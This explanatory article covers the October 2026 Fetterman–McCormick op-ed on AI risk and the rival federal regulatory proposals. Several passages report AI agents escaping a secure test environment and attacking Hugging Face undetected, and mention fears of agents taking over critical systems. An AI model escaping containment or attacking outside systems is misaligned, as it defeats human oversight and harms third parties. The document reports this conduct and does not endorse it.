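# The Fetterman–McCormick call for a bipartisan assessment of AI risks

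## What the two senators published and what led up to it

On Thursday, 1 October 2026, Pennsylvania's two US senators, Democrat John Fetterman and Republican Dave McCormick, published an opinion article called "How to Regulate AI" in The Free Press, an online news and opinion outlet. They asked for "a clear, bipartisan, country-over-party assessment of the risks of AI". They said such an assessment would have to accept that the AI revolution is inevitable, that the stakes of the race with China are existential, and that people only partly understand the technology. The summary below relies on the fullest account of the article, John Cole's *Senators team up on ‘how to regulate AI’* (2026) in the Williamsport Sun-Gazette.

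The senators begin with the resignation of a 27-year-old employee of the AI company Anthropic, who had posted on X that AI could end humanity. "All hell broke loose," they write in the opening lines listed by the Office of Senator Dave McCormick. They call AI the Manhattan Project of the modern era, after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and warn that the United States would put its way of life at risk by ceding the lead to China. They still want guardrails, first for children and workers, whom they call the "uncompromisables". They propose national safeguards for children, such as age thresholds for using AI, and training for workers, although they read the early data as showing that AI creates jobs, especially blue-collar ones. They also worry about the concentration of wealth, so they say all Americans should own a stake in what AI earns.

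### Two senators from one state

Every US state elects two senators to six-year terms. The terms are staggered, so voters normally fill the two seats in different years. A closely divided state can choose a Democrat in one election and a Republican in the next, as Pennsylvania did in 2022 and 2024.

Fetterman was mayor of Braddock, a small steel town outside Pittsburgh, for 13 years and then Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor before he won his Senate seat in 2022. McCormick graduated from West Point, served in the Gulf War, held a senior post at the Treasury under George W. Bush and later ran Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge funds. He first ran for the seat Fetterman now holds, but narrowly lost the Republican primary in 2022. In 2024 he ran for the state's other Senate seat and beat the Democratic incumbent, Bob Casey. In a campaign piece for Fox News that year, he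 presented himself as a seventh-generation Pennsylvanian and a political outsider. Neither man was on the ballot in November 2026.

Fetterman and McCormick have often appeared together. In early June 2025 they debated each other at the Edward M. Kennedy Institute in Boston. The following month McCormick hosted an energy summit in Pittsburgh that ended in commitments of billions of dollars for data centers, the facilities that house AI chips. The Daily Signal's *Dave McCormick Pens Inaugural Letter to Pennsylvania Voters* describes the summit and his close work with Fetterman on several issues that year. Capitol Releases' *David McCormick*, an archive of the senator's publications, lists a joint bill on the addiction treatment workforce in August 2026. On 25 September, six days before the op-ed, the pair joined two other senators in a bill to keep Chinese transceivers, devices that send and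 receive data, out of US national security systems.

Fetterman and McCormick also raise campaign money together, which is rarer. Their joint fundraising committee, which divides donations among its member campaigns, took in $261,000 in its first months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Washington Examiner's *Fetterman pledges not to campaign against Republican Dave McCormick* reported that Fetterman has also promised not to campaign against McCormick in 2030.

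Fetterman had broken with much of his party on AI well before October. In May 2026 he called Democratic demands for a moratorium "lunacy" and a "China-first" policy, and described himself as the one Democrat who would stand up and say so. The conservative site Townhall quotes these remarks with approval in *Democrats Are on the Wrong Side of History With AI* (2026). In August Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an order restricting data centers. Fetterman responded on X that he rejected "AI doomsdaying", according to the Washington Examiner's *Fetterman rejects data center and AI ‘doomsdaying’ after Shapiro executive order*. The joint byline is therefore weak evidence of what most Democrats in Congress would accept.

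McCormick had spoken of AI's dangers as well as its promise since at least April, when Axios published *AI's revolution comes with risks, Sen. McCormick says* (2026). He usually put the promise first. Downard's *McCormick* (2026) reports that in May he compared AI to the printing press and called the present "the most consequential moment of change in human history". His fullest statement was *Master of Our Fate*, a speech on 29 July at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York. The press release from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senator McCormick Unveils Vision for American AI Leadership in Major Address* (2026), describes an "existential race" with China and a plan to win it while protecting workers and children. Much of the op-ed's programme was therefore in place six weeks before the resignation that opens the op-ed.

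McCormick also has a family tie to the industry. His wife, Dina Powell McCormick, joined Meta's leadership in January 2026. The Washington Examiner's *David McCormick* page includes the appointment among its stories.

### The technology in dispute

Meta is one of a handful of companies that make frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to define this group of companies in a draft bill in June 2026. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the bill's "large frontier developers" are companies that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would all qualify.

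Training and running such models takes computing power ("compute"), most of which comes from specialised chips. The chips need buildings and a great deal of electricity. This is why debates about AI in Washington so often turn to power plants or to which chips China may buy.

An AI agent uses tools such as code and web access to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A person has to act on a chatbot's dangerous advice for it to cause harm, whereas an agent can take the action itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the developers failed to detect it. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that unpredictable models with powerful digital tools can do serious harm without being superintelligent.

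Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. Bills in Congress define it differently, which matters because a loose definition could cover systems already on sale. Some researchers expect AI to reach that level by improving itself, with each generation of models doing the research for the next. This prospect prompted the events of September.

### September 2026

On 8 September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and it has long presented itself as more safety-minded than other leading developers, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He had been at Anthropic for four months, according to Axios' *Behind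 the Curtain* (2026), which reported that his post had 142 million views by 10 September.

Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also charged that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), publicly agreed with the first charge. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his reply, in which he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade, a longer period than Coxon's, at more than 10%. He was milder than Coxon about conduct. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", but conceded that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly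 on track to find one.

Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that concern among employees increases with seniority. Fortune (2026) reports that he said people with these concerns keep building AI because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would get there first. The second reason is close to the argument politicians make about China, with a rival company in place of a rival country.

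Warnings from inside the industry were not new, and sceptics had long suspected companies of talking up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his post was a marketing stunt. The suspicion fits a company's publicity better than a man who had just resigned and accused both of his employers of gambling with people's lives. But the posts are good evidence of what some researchers believe and much weaker evidence of how likely the catastrophe is. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that senior scientists at rival laboratories backed the warning and a top Pentagon official rejected it.

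Some of the concern came from leaders of the AI companies. OpenAI's research chief, Jakub Pachocki, had published his own worries a few days before Coxon's post. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay for pacing the development of frontier AI. According to Axios, the companies' worst-case scenario was that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the congressional elections on 3 November.

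Within about 48 hours of the post, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who had recently proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, cited the warning as an admission by the people building the technology. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that by 14 September members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. A day later, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on theirs, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

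They had to press because a bill is much harder to pass than to introduce. Any member of the House or the Senate can introduce a bill, which then normally goes to a committee, and most bills never get further. If the committee approves it, the leaders of the majority party largely decide whether the full chamber votes on it. The House passes bills by simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, so most contested bills need support from both parties. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of a two-year Congress, and the Congress sitting in September 2026 had until early January 2027. An op-ed has no formal role in this process, but two senators who want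 an assessment can write a bill that orders one.

On 15 September Sanders appeared at a gathering in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly alongside Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Both wanted urgent legislation to slow AI down. The Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* contrasts this unlikely agreement with a debate that still divided mostly along party lines. The Democratic leaders in both chambers called for urgent action, while Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warned that hasty regulation would lose the race to China and said that the laboratories should "self-police". President Trump dismissed AI's supposed risks to humanity as a "hoax" and called advocates of a slowdown "treasonists". In polls, about eight in ten Americans supported regulation even if it slowed innovation, which put the public closer to the Democratic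 leaders.

On 18 September, Fetterman compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project while speaking by video to an AI conference in Pittsburgh, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Fetterman compares AI race to Manhattan Project* (2026). The comparison also appeared in the op-ed two weeks later. Despite the early rush in Congress, lawmakers agreed on little about what to do, Nix (2026) reported on 25 September in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*.

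The White House acted before Congress did. On 29 September, two weeks after his "hoax" posts, Trump hosted the heads of AI companies, who signed a voluntary accord on internal and external safety reviews of new models. Supporters of a moratorium on data centers considered this far too little, and Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* dismissed it as "promises" from an industry blinded by profit. In their article two days after the accord, Fetterman and McCormick called it a "positive starting point" but added that more would be required.

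## The senators' case for guardrails without slowing down

Fetterman and McCormick argue that the United States can protect people from AI and still keep its lead over China, whereas politicians in the September debate tended to treat safety and speed as alternatives. The senators want any assessment of the risks to start from what they call three "inescapable realities", quoted in the Williamsport Sun-Gazette, each of which limits what the assessment could recommend.

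The senators' premise is that AI will arrive whatever Washington does, which rules out a ban and leaves the questions of who leads and under what rules. But much of the argument in September was about how fast AI should arrive. By the middle of that month, OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for international policy to slow its development, according to WPSU's *Shapiro calls on Trump to regulate artificial intelligence development* (2026). An inevitable technology could still take five years or fifteen to arrive, so someone can accept the senators' premise and still favour a slowdown.

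If losing the AI race with China would be an existential defeat, a safety rule that makes the country lose its lead is worth having only if it prevents something comparably bad. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation opens the article, was warning of something worse, the death of everyone, whereas the senators mean the loss of an American way of life. The senators put no odds on either outcome in the quoted lines. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Weighing a figure like that against the danger from China is about the most useful thing an assessment could do, but the senators want the assessors to treat the danger from China as given.

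An assessment is needed because human understanding of AI is limited. Legislators who do not understand a technology can easily regulate the wrong part of it, but the same ignorance is also a reason to hold back a powerful system until someone has tested it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful, and the institute wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer. The senators therefore share this premise with people who want considerably stronger measures.

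### Two comparisons and a list of safeguards

The comparison with the Manhattan Project gives the argument urgency, but following it literally would mean far more government control than either senator has asked for. The US Army ran that project in secret, and after the war Congress put atomic energy under a civilian federal commission. By contrast, private companies build frontier AI and sell it to the public.

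Their other comparison is closer to what they propose. They write that AI needs protective guardrails, just as a safe car needs a gas pedal, a brake and seat belts. A brake slows the car, while a seat belt makes a crash less harmful without affecting speed. The safeguards the senators go on to name all work like seat belts. Age thresholds and job training would not delay the release of a dangerous model, and nothing in the quoted lines corresponds to a brake.

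The senators call children and workers the "uncompromisables", meaning that the country should not sacrifice their interests to move faster in its competition with China. For children, they propose a federal age threshold, but they don't say what the age would be, which systems it would cover, or how companies would check it. Such laws have been hard to write despite agreement on the aim. Congress has been debating how to protect children online since the late 1990s, according to an opinion article from the Office of Representative Liccardo, a California Democrat.

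The senators recall the damage that globalisation did to the working-class towns where they grew up. For workers, they propose vigilance and training, which is modest compared with that damage but fits their reading of the early data. On wealth, they do not say how they would spread ownership. A tax-favoured savings account and a government seizure of shares would both give Americans a stake, but few people who like one would accept the other.

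The senators are more definite that the September accord is not enough. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, and according to the Associated Press it left room for future regulation. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, dismisses this kind of self-regulation as tantamount to no regulation. Fetterman and McCormick are less harsh. They write that "more will be required" but do not say from whom, so they could mean a statute or another round of promises.

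The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued in January that voluntary standards work only when backed by a credible threat of regulation. The op-ed can generously be read as a small threat of that kind, from two senators the industry has reason to regard as friends. The threat would be stronger if they had named the rule companies would face for breaking their commitments.

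The article's proposals also don't fully match its opening warning that AI could end humanity. The assessment is the only proposal that might reduce that risk, since an age threshold would do nothing about it, so the assessment's design matters a good deal. The senators do not say in the quoted text who would conduct it, by when, or with what legal effect. A committee of senators would produce a very different document from a federal agency with access to unreleased models. "Bipartisan" suggests members chosen by both parties, which could help the findings survive a change of government. But it does not guarantee technical competence, and a panel chosen for party balance may find it easiest to agree on harms that are already well known.

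The missing deadline matters because AI develops quickly. A panel that took two years would describe models that their developers had already replaced. A finding of serious danger could legally oblige an agency to act, or it could have no legal effect and only give both sides material to quote.

### McCormick's July speech

McCormick had been more specific when he spoke only for himself at the Manhattan Institute on 29 July. *Senator McCormick Unveils Vision for American AI Leadership* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2026) gives his remarks as prepared. He said he was neither an optimist nor a pessimist about AI. He distrusted both the "doomers" who predict mass unemployment and the utopians who promise effortless abundance and resist any guardrails. He admitted that he did not understand AI as well as he should, although he spent more time on it than many of his colleagues.

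He built the speech around jobs, wealth, children, national security and infrastructure. He was blunter about jobs than the quoted lines of the op-ed, saying that AI would eliminate some jobs even as it created others, and that too many workers would be left behind unless the country acted. Congress had already extended Pell Grants, a form of federal student aid, to short courses, and he wanted it to go further. He also wanted employers to equip their staff to work with AI.

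In July, McCormick said he expected AI to widen the wealth divide by rewarding those who own the models, the compute and the shares. He rejected what he described as Bernie Sanders's proposal to seize half the industry's equity. He considered Invest America accounts and tax credits for school choice more promising, and presented both as ways for people to invest voluntarily in their fellow Americans. He conceded that the scale of the problem demanded more and challenged "serious thinkers" to come up with it. The op-ed's brevity therefore doesn't explain why it lacks a mechanism, since McCormick didn't have one in July either.

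He wanted to bar children under sixteen from social media and abolish AI models that groom, sexualise, deceive or prey on minors. On national security, he asked Congress to pass his Remote Access Security Act, which would stop Chinese users from reaching advanced chips through the cloud. He also backed a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. He spent the most time on infrastructure, proposing a covenant between data center developers and the communities around them.

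Much of this reappears in the October article in a shorter and softer form. The age thresholds for AI seem to be new, since the age limit in July applied to social media. The call for an assessment is also new. In July McCormick said nothing about AI escaping human control, and the doomers he had in mind were worried about work. Six weeks later Coxon's resignation put human extinction at the centre of the debate, and calling for an assessment let McCormick acknowledge that fear without endorsing it.

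The speech also comes closer than the other text to calling for slowing AI development. McCormick wanted any regulatory review to be "swift and light", except for models that pose credible biological, cyber or nuclear risks, which he said "demand extraordinary scrutiny". This is a sensible way to use a regulator's limited time. Most AI products have no bearing on weapons, and a long review of each would delay useful products for little gain in safety.

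But the exception may cover more models than the rule. Nobody can tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon without testing it, so even a light system has to begin with tests good enough to sort the models. Cyber risk is even harder to sort by, because the skill that lets a model find and repair a software flaw also lets it find one to exploit. If most frontier models pose a credible cyber risk, most need extraordinary scrutiny, and only products that worried few people to begin with would get the swift and light treatment. McCormick did not say who would sort the models or whether a model could fail.

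He also wanted open-source and open-weight development to remain the default, which is hard to reconcile with the exception. Once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone can copy them and the developer cannot take them back, so the scrutiny of a dangerous open-weight model would have to come before release.

McCormick did not want to go further than this. He thought the five issues did not require a comprehensive rulebook, and he called writing one a "fool's errand" because too much is changing, unknown and at stake. Some Democrats have similar doubts. The article from the Office of Representative Liccardo argues that traditional regulation fails because neural networks are opaque, and it calls for a referee instead of a regulator.

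The pace of change is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of a statute. It is a weaker reason to avoid general duties, since Congress could require independent testing and let an agency choose and update the tests. The appeal to high stakes is even weaker. The Common Dreams piece draws the opposite conclusion from the same stakes, arguing that only rules that apply beforehand are useful because nobody can pay compensation for a catastrophe on that scale.

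McCormick wanted coordination between government and industry rather than a rulebook, and his example was the industrial mobilisation of the Second World War. In his telling, Washington set the objective, placed the orders, convened industry and left the building to companies. This example suits his policy much better than the Manhattan Project does, because it leaves the companies in charge of the work. It is less helpful on safety, because a government buying tanks wants as many as it can get, so its interests and the manufacturer's mostly coincide.

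### A regulator that the industry pays for

In his one sentence on the institution that might do the scrutinising, McCormick said the Administration should continue working with industry on clear standards, "potentially through a FINRA-style framework".

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that supervises stockbrokers in the United States. The firms it supervises pay for it. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA, approves most changes to its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The arrangement works because federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that is expelled cannot simply carry on.

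An AI body of the same strength would therefore need an act of Congress, but McCormick addressed his suggestion to the Administration. He wanted the framework to include frontier labs, open-source developers, startups, investors, workers and users. He did not say whether companies would have to join or the body could block a release.

Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, published a much fuller version the same summer. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a standards body backed by the US government, funded by the AI labs, and overseen by a board with a majority of independent technical experts. The body would test frontier models for cyber and biological dangers, and for deception and other risks of AI agents. At first, labs would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have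 to pass them before deployment in the United States.

Under the plan, benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier models, and the body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on tests relevant to national security. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* adds that the plan would encourage frontier labs to vet key staff, tighten their internal security and put adequate resources into safety research. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* reports that the body could even coordinate a slowdown in development if one became necessary, a power McCormick has not asked for.

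The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. The industry had its own reasons to want a predictable procedure, since the White House had recently imposed a temporary export ban on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns. Amodei agreed with the direction, but in June he had argued for a regulator with statutory power to block unsafe models, closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. According to TechCentral, the lab chiefs now agreed that Washington should regulate them and differed mainly over who should hold the authority.

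Industry funding is the obvious weak point. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is a fool to say AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Regulatory Review cites the 2008 financial crisis as an example of what happens when industries regulate themselves without meaningful oversight. That example is a stronger argument against the September accord than against a body that answers to a federal agency and can bar its members from the market. A FINRA-style body with voluntary membership would be much more like the accord.

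Critics of such schemes often allege regulatory capture, in which large firms welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford. Hassabis would exempt startups and academic models, which The Decoder notes largely answers this criticism. McCormick's list included startups, so his version might not. Neither man has really addressed the other form of capture, in which a watchdog is lenient with the companies that fund it. An independent majority on the board would help, depending on who appointed it. It is also unclear why a Chinese developer would submit its models to an American body, unless it badly wanted to sell in the American market.

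### Fetterman's route to the joint text

Fetterman made none of the July proposals. He signed the October article, but the lines quoted from it mention neither a FINRA-style body nor light review. In his own statements on AI, which are mostly short, he has talked far more about building the technology than about restraining it.

Fetterman was enthusiastic about AI from early on. When McCormick held his Pittsburgh energy summit in July 2025, Fetterman wrote on X that the two of them were "both Team PA" and believed in AI's "transformative potential", according to TribLive. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later proposed halting new data centers until the country had strong national safeguards. Fetterman replied in a post on 25 March 2026, quoted by the Latin Times, that America could put "appropriate guardrails in place without handing the win on AI to China". This is also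 the central idea of the op-ed. He did not say which guardrails he meant. In May, while attacking his party's calls for a moratorium, he described his position on AI as "country over party", Townhall reported. The October article also describes the assessment as "country-over-party".

Fetterman's posts that made news in August did not mention guardrails. Early that month, he responded to reports that Sanders was considering a pause on AI development by warning that America must lead or "live under China's rules". In his "AI doomsdaying" post of 22 August, he said that China was fuelling America's overreaction and benefiting from it. Fox News' *Fetterman aligns with Trump on AI push* (2026) reports both remarks. On 31 August, he backed Trump's call to "Let Data Reign" and wrote of a "war for AI supremacy".

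Fetterman acknowledged in the same post that this would hurt him among Democrats. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *John Fetterman backs Donald Trump on data centers* (2026) cites a poll from the previous week in which 69% of Democratic voters in Pennsylvania had an unfavourable opinion of him and 77% opposed building data centers. He does not face re-election until 2028. It is hard to see his position as an attempt to please his party, which is some reason to think he means it.

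Coxon's post followed eight days later. Ten days after that, Fetterman made his Manhattan Project comparison at the AI Horizons summit in Pittsburgh. Governor Josh Shapiro, also a Democrat, had spoken there the day before. Shapiro told the audience "I am not a doomer" but asked Washington to regulate AI as it does other industries that significantly affect people's lives, WPSU reported. He also wanted the United States to press China for "practical guardrails".

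The op-ed mostly restates what Fetterman had been arguing since March, that America should build AI, add guardrails and refuse a moratorium. It adds detail on some of the guardrails, with age thresholds and training for workers. It also commits him to the view that people only partly understand the technology, which doesn't fit well with his confidence in August that the alarm was hyperbole. By asking for more than the September accord, he has moved slightly away from Trump, who prefers the industry to police itself.

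Fetterman can consistently reject "doomsdaying" and ask for an assessment if he expects the assessors to find risks that guardrails can manage. The two positions would conflict if the assessors decided that Coxon was roughly right. In the quoted text, neither senator says what he would want the country to do in that case.

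## Rival positions in Washington

Many of Fetterman and McCormick's colleagues had made up their minds about AI before the op-ed appeared. Some wanted binding laws for AI developers immediately, and a smaller group around Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most powerful systems. President Trump, the Republican leaders of the House and many libertarians preferred to rely on the companies' promises and existing laws.

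### Binding safety law now

Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, thinks talk of human extinction is "over the top", but he still wants a safety law. In *'I'm not a doomer'*, a September Reuters interview carried by The Straits Times, he worries about swarms of AI agents taking over a banking or water system or a hospital. Harm on that scale would justify mandatory standards, so the case for legislating doesn't depend on whether Jacob Coxon was right about the end of the decade.

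Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, argues more from incentives. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for the biggest stock market launches in history would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense. His argument holds even if everyone is honest, because a company that delays a model loses the sales itself, while most of the people it protects are strangers. A rule for every American developer would at least stop careful ones from losing business to careless ones. Schatz does not claim to know whether AI agents will kill anyone, but he told Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that they were already escaping and causing real harm.

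Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the government to do the testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which predates the September panic, would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers whose systems crossed a set compute threshold would have to take part and submit their models for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The choice of department makes some sense, since it owns the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and can draw on people cleared to handle secrets about them.

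Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss dangerous models unless someone had the authority to lower it.

Hawley calls the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, and stresses the need to track national security risks. The bill would still make a federal test a condition of selling a frontier model. In September, he and Blumenthal told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", Solender reported. By then Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

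*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Mark Warner's office, describes a July package of bills on workers, infrastructure and security. By late September he had narrowed this to the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which he brought to the Senate floor with Schatz and Andy Kim of New Jersey. It would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to write enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, Roll Call reported. Demis Hassabis's plan asks for at most 30 days' access before release, and at first only from volunteers. Under Warner's bill, developers would also have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

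In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would leave more of the work to private auditors. They introduced their FRONTIER Act in July with two more members from each party. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Trahan's office, lists duties that vary with the developer's size: model cards (documents that describe a model's abilities and limits), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. A new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict AI development by a company whose actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that refused to comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

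A secretary who must wait until a catastrophe is "imminent" may act too late to prevent it. A looser test would give a political appointee great power over a handful of companies, and the temporary export ban on Anthropic's models earlier in the year had already shown that an administration will use such power.

The FRONTIER Act would also replace state rules on catastrophic risk with a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting. Lawyers call this preemption. The June draft that preceded it would have overridden state laws on AI models for three years but kept state laws on how people use AI, as ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) explains. A state could then still regulate an employer's use of AI in hiring, but could not tell a developer how to test a model. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called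 preemption a "non-starter" in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Democrats who like their states' laws also oppose it.

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, has been negotiating a separate Senate bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. It would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe. The commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test products, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters, which wrote the story, could not determine what would count as "reasonable". Ordinary negligence law is also vague on this point, and judges have clarified it over many cases, but clarifying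 the AI standard that way would require many catastrophes.

The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. They had not settled how much power the government would have. Much would depend on whether the model could be sold during the case, since a long delay would hurt the developer if it couldn't and expose the public to the risk if it could.

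Cruz opposed Warner's bill, saying that it gave too much authority to the safety board and the Commerce Department and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". If Cruz accepts the blocking power that his own negotiators discussed, he and Warner disagree more about who should make the final decision to block a model than about whether the government may block one. They are further apart on China. Cruz describes AI as an economic and ideological race, while Warner wants the United States to work with China and other countries to stop bad actors.

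Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published an outline on 7 October with six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms. The libertarian Cato Institute, a critic of the plan, gives a detailed account of it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose guidance is usually voluntary, would set the safety standards, and both government and independent auditors would examine models. Cantwell writes in her introduction that companies should not release covered models until an independent audit has confirmed that they meet the standards. Her later section on audits does not repeat this condition, so it is unclear whether a failed audit would block a model's release. She also asks companies to help pay for worker training and wants protections for young users, which makes her plan broader than Warner's.

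Warner was reviewing the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune draft in September but did not back it as a first step. He told Reuters that a lot of it dealt with disclosing incidents after they happened. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he said. His complaint seems inconsistent with Senate aides' description of the draft a few days earlier, which included a power to block releases, but the text was still changing.

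He has a good point about timing. A report cannot undo an attack on a hospital, and a company can report only what it notices. OpenAI's developers failed to detect the attack on Hugging Face. But the agents behind it escaped during a test, and a rule that counts back 45 days from a model's release could easily miss such an accident. The FRONTIER Act goes further because it would let the commerce secretary restrict development as well as release. Incident reports are also useful, because testers need to know how earlier models went wrong to decide what to look for in the next one.

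None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking their leaders for a vote, and Obernolte and Trahan were still promoting their bill. On 29 September Warner tried to pass his by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, and Cruz objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner promised to keep trying. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. By the end of the month, Klobuchar and Cruz were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cantwell had published principles rather than a bill. On 4 December the Associated Press reported no clear consensus on which core ideas could make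 it into a final law, or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

Supporters of binding law differ from Fetterman and McCormick mainly over whether to legislate before studying the risks. Two weeks before the two senators published their proposal, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had turned down a very similar one. On 16 September he asked the Senate to fast-track a bill that would make developers of advanced AI install a kill switch, which the companies would control. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that doctors might have to build one into software for analysing prescriptions. He offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards instead, but Kennedy refused, saying another study could mean more delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul's concern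 that the bill is too broad is reasonable, though a tighter definition of advanced AI would address most of it.

Fetterman and McCormick could vote for several of these bills without giving up any of their three premises. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would itself be a kind of assessment, in which the government would examine each new frontier model. McCormick's call in July for "extraordinary scrutiny" of biological, cyber and nuclear risks is close to what Cruz says he is working on. Thune believes that Congress can put guardrails around the worst threats without harming America's position in the AI race, which is nearly the op-ed's thesis. But Fetterman and McCormick have not endorsed, at least in the lines quoted from their article, a legal duty on frontier developers to prove anything before they release a model.

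### A ban or a pause

On 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently forbid companies to develop or deploy superintelligence. Sanders has also proposed pausing AI development until federal safety rules are in place, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, took up the proposal during his campaign.

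In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called it "insane" to keep building a technology that many of the most knowledgeable people say humans cannot control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the AI companies' project to Russian roulette. He said the companies are telling everyone that if they create superintelligence, there is a good chance human life ends.

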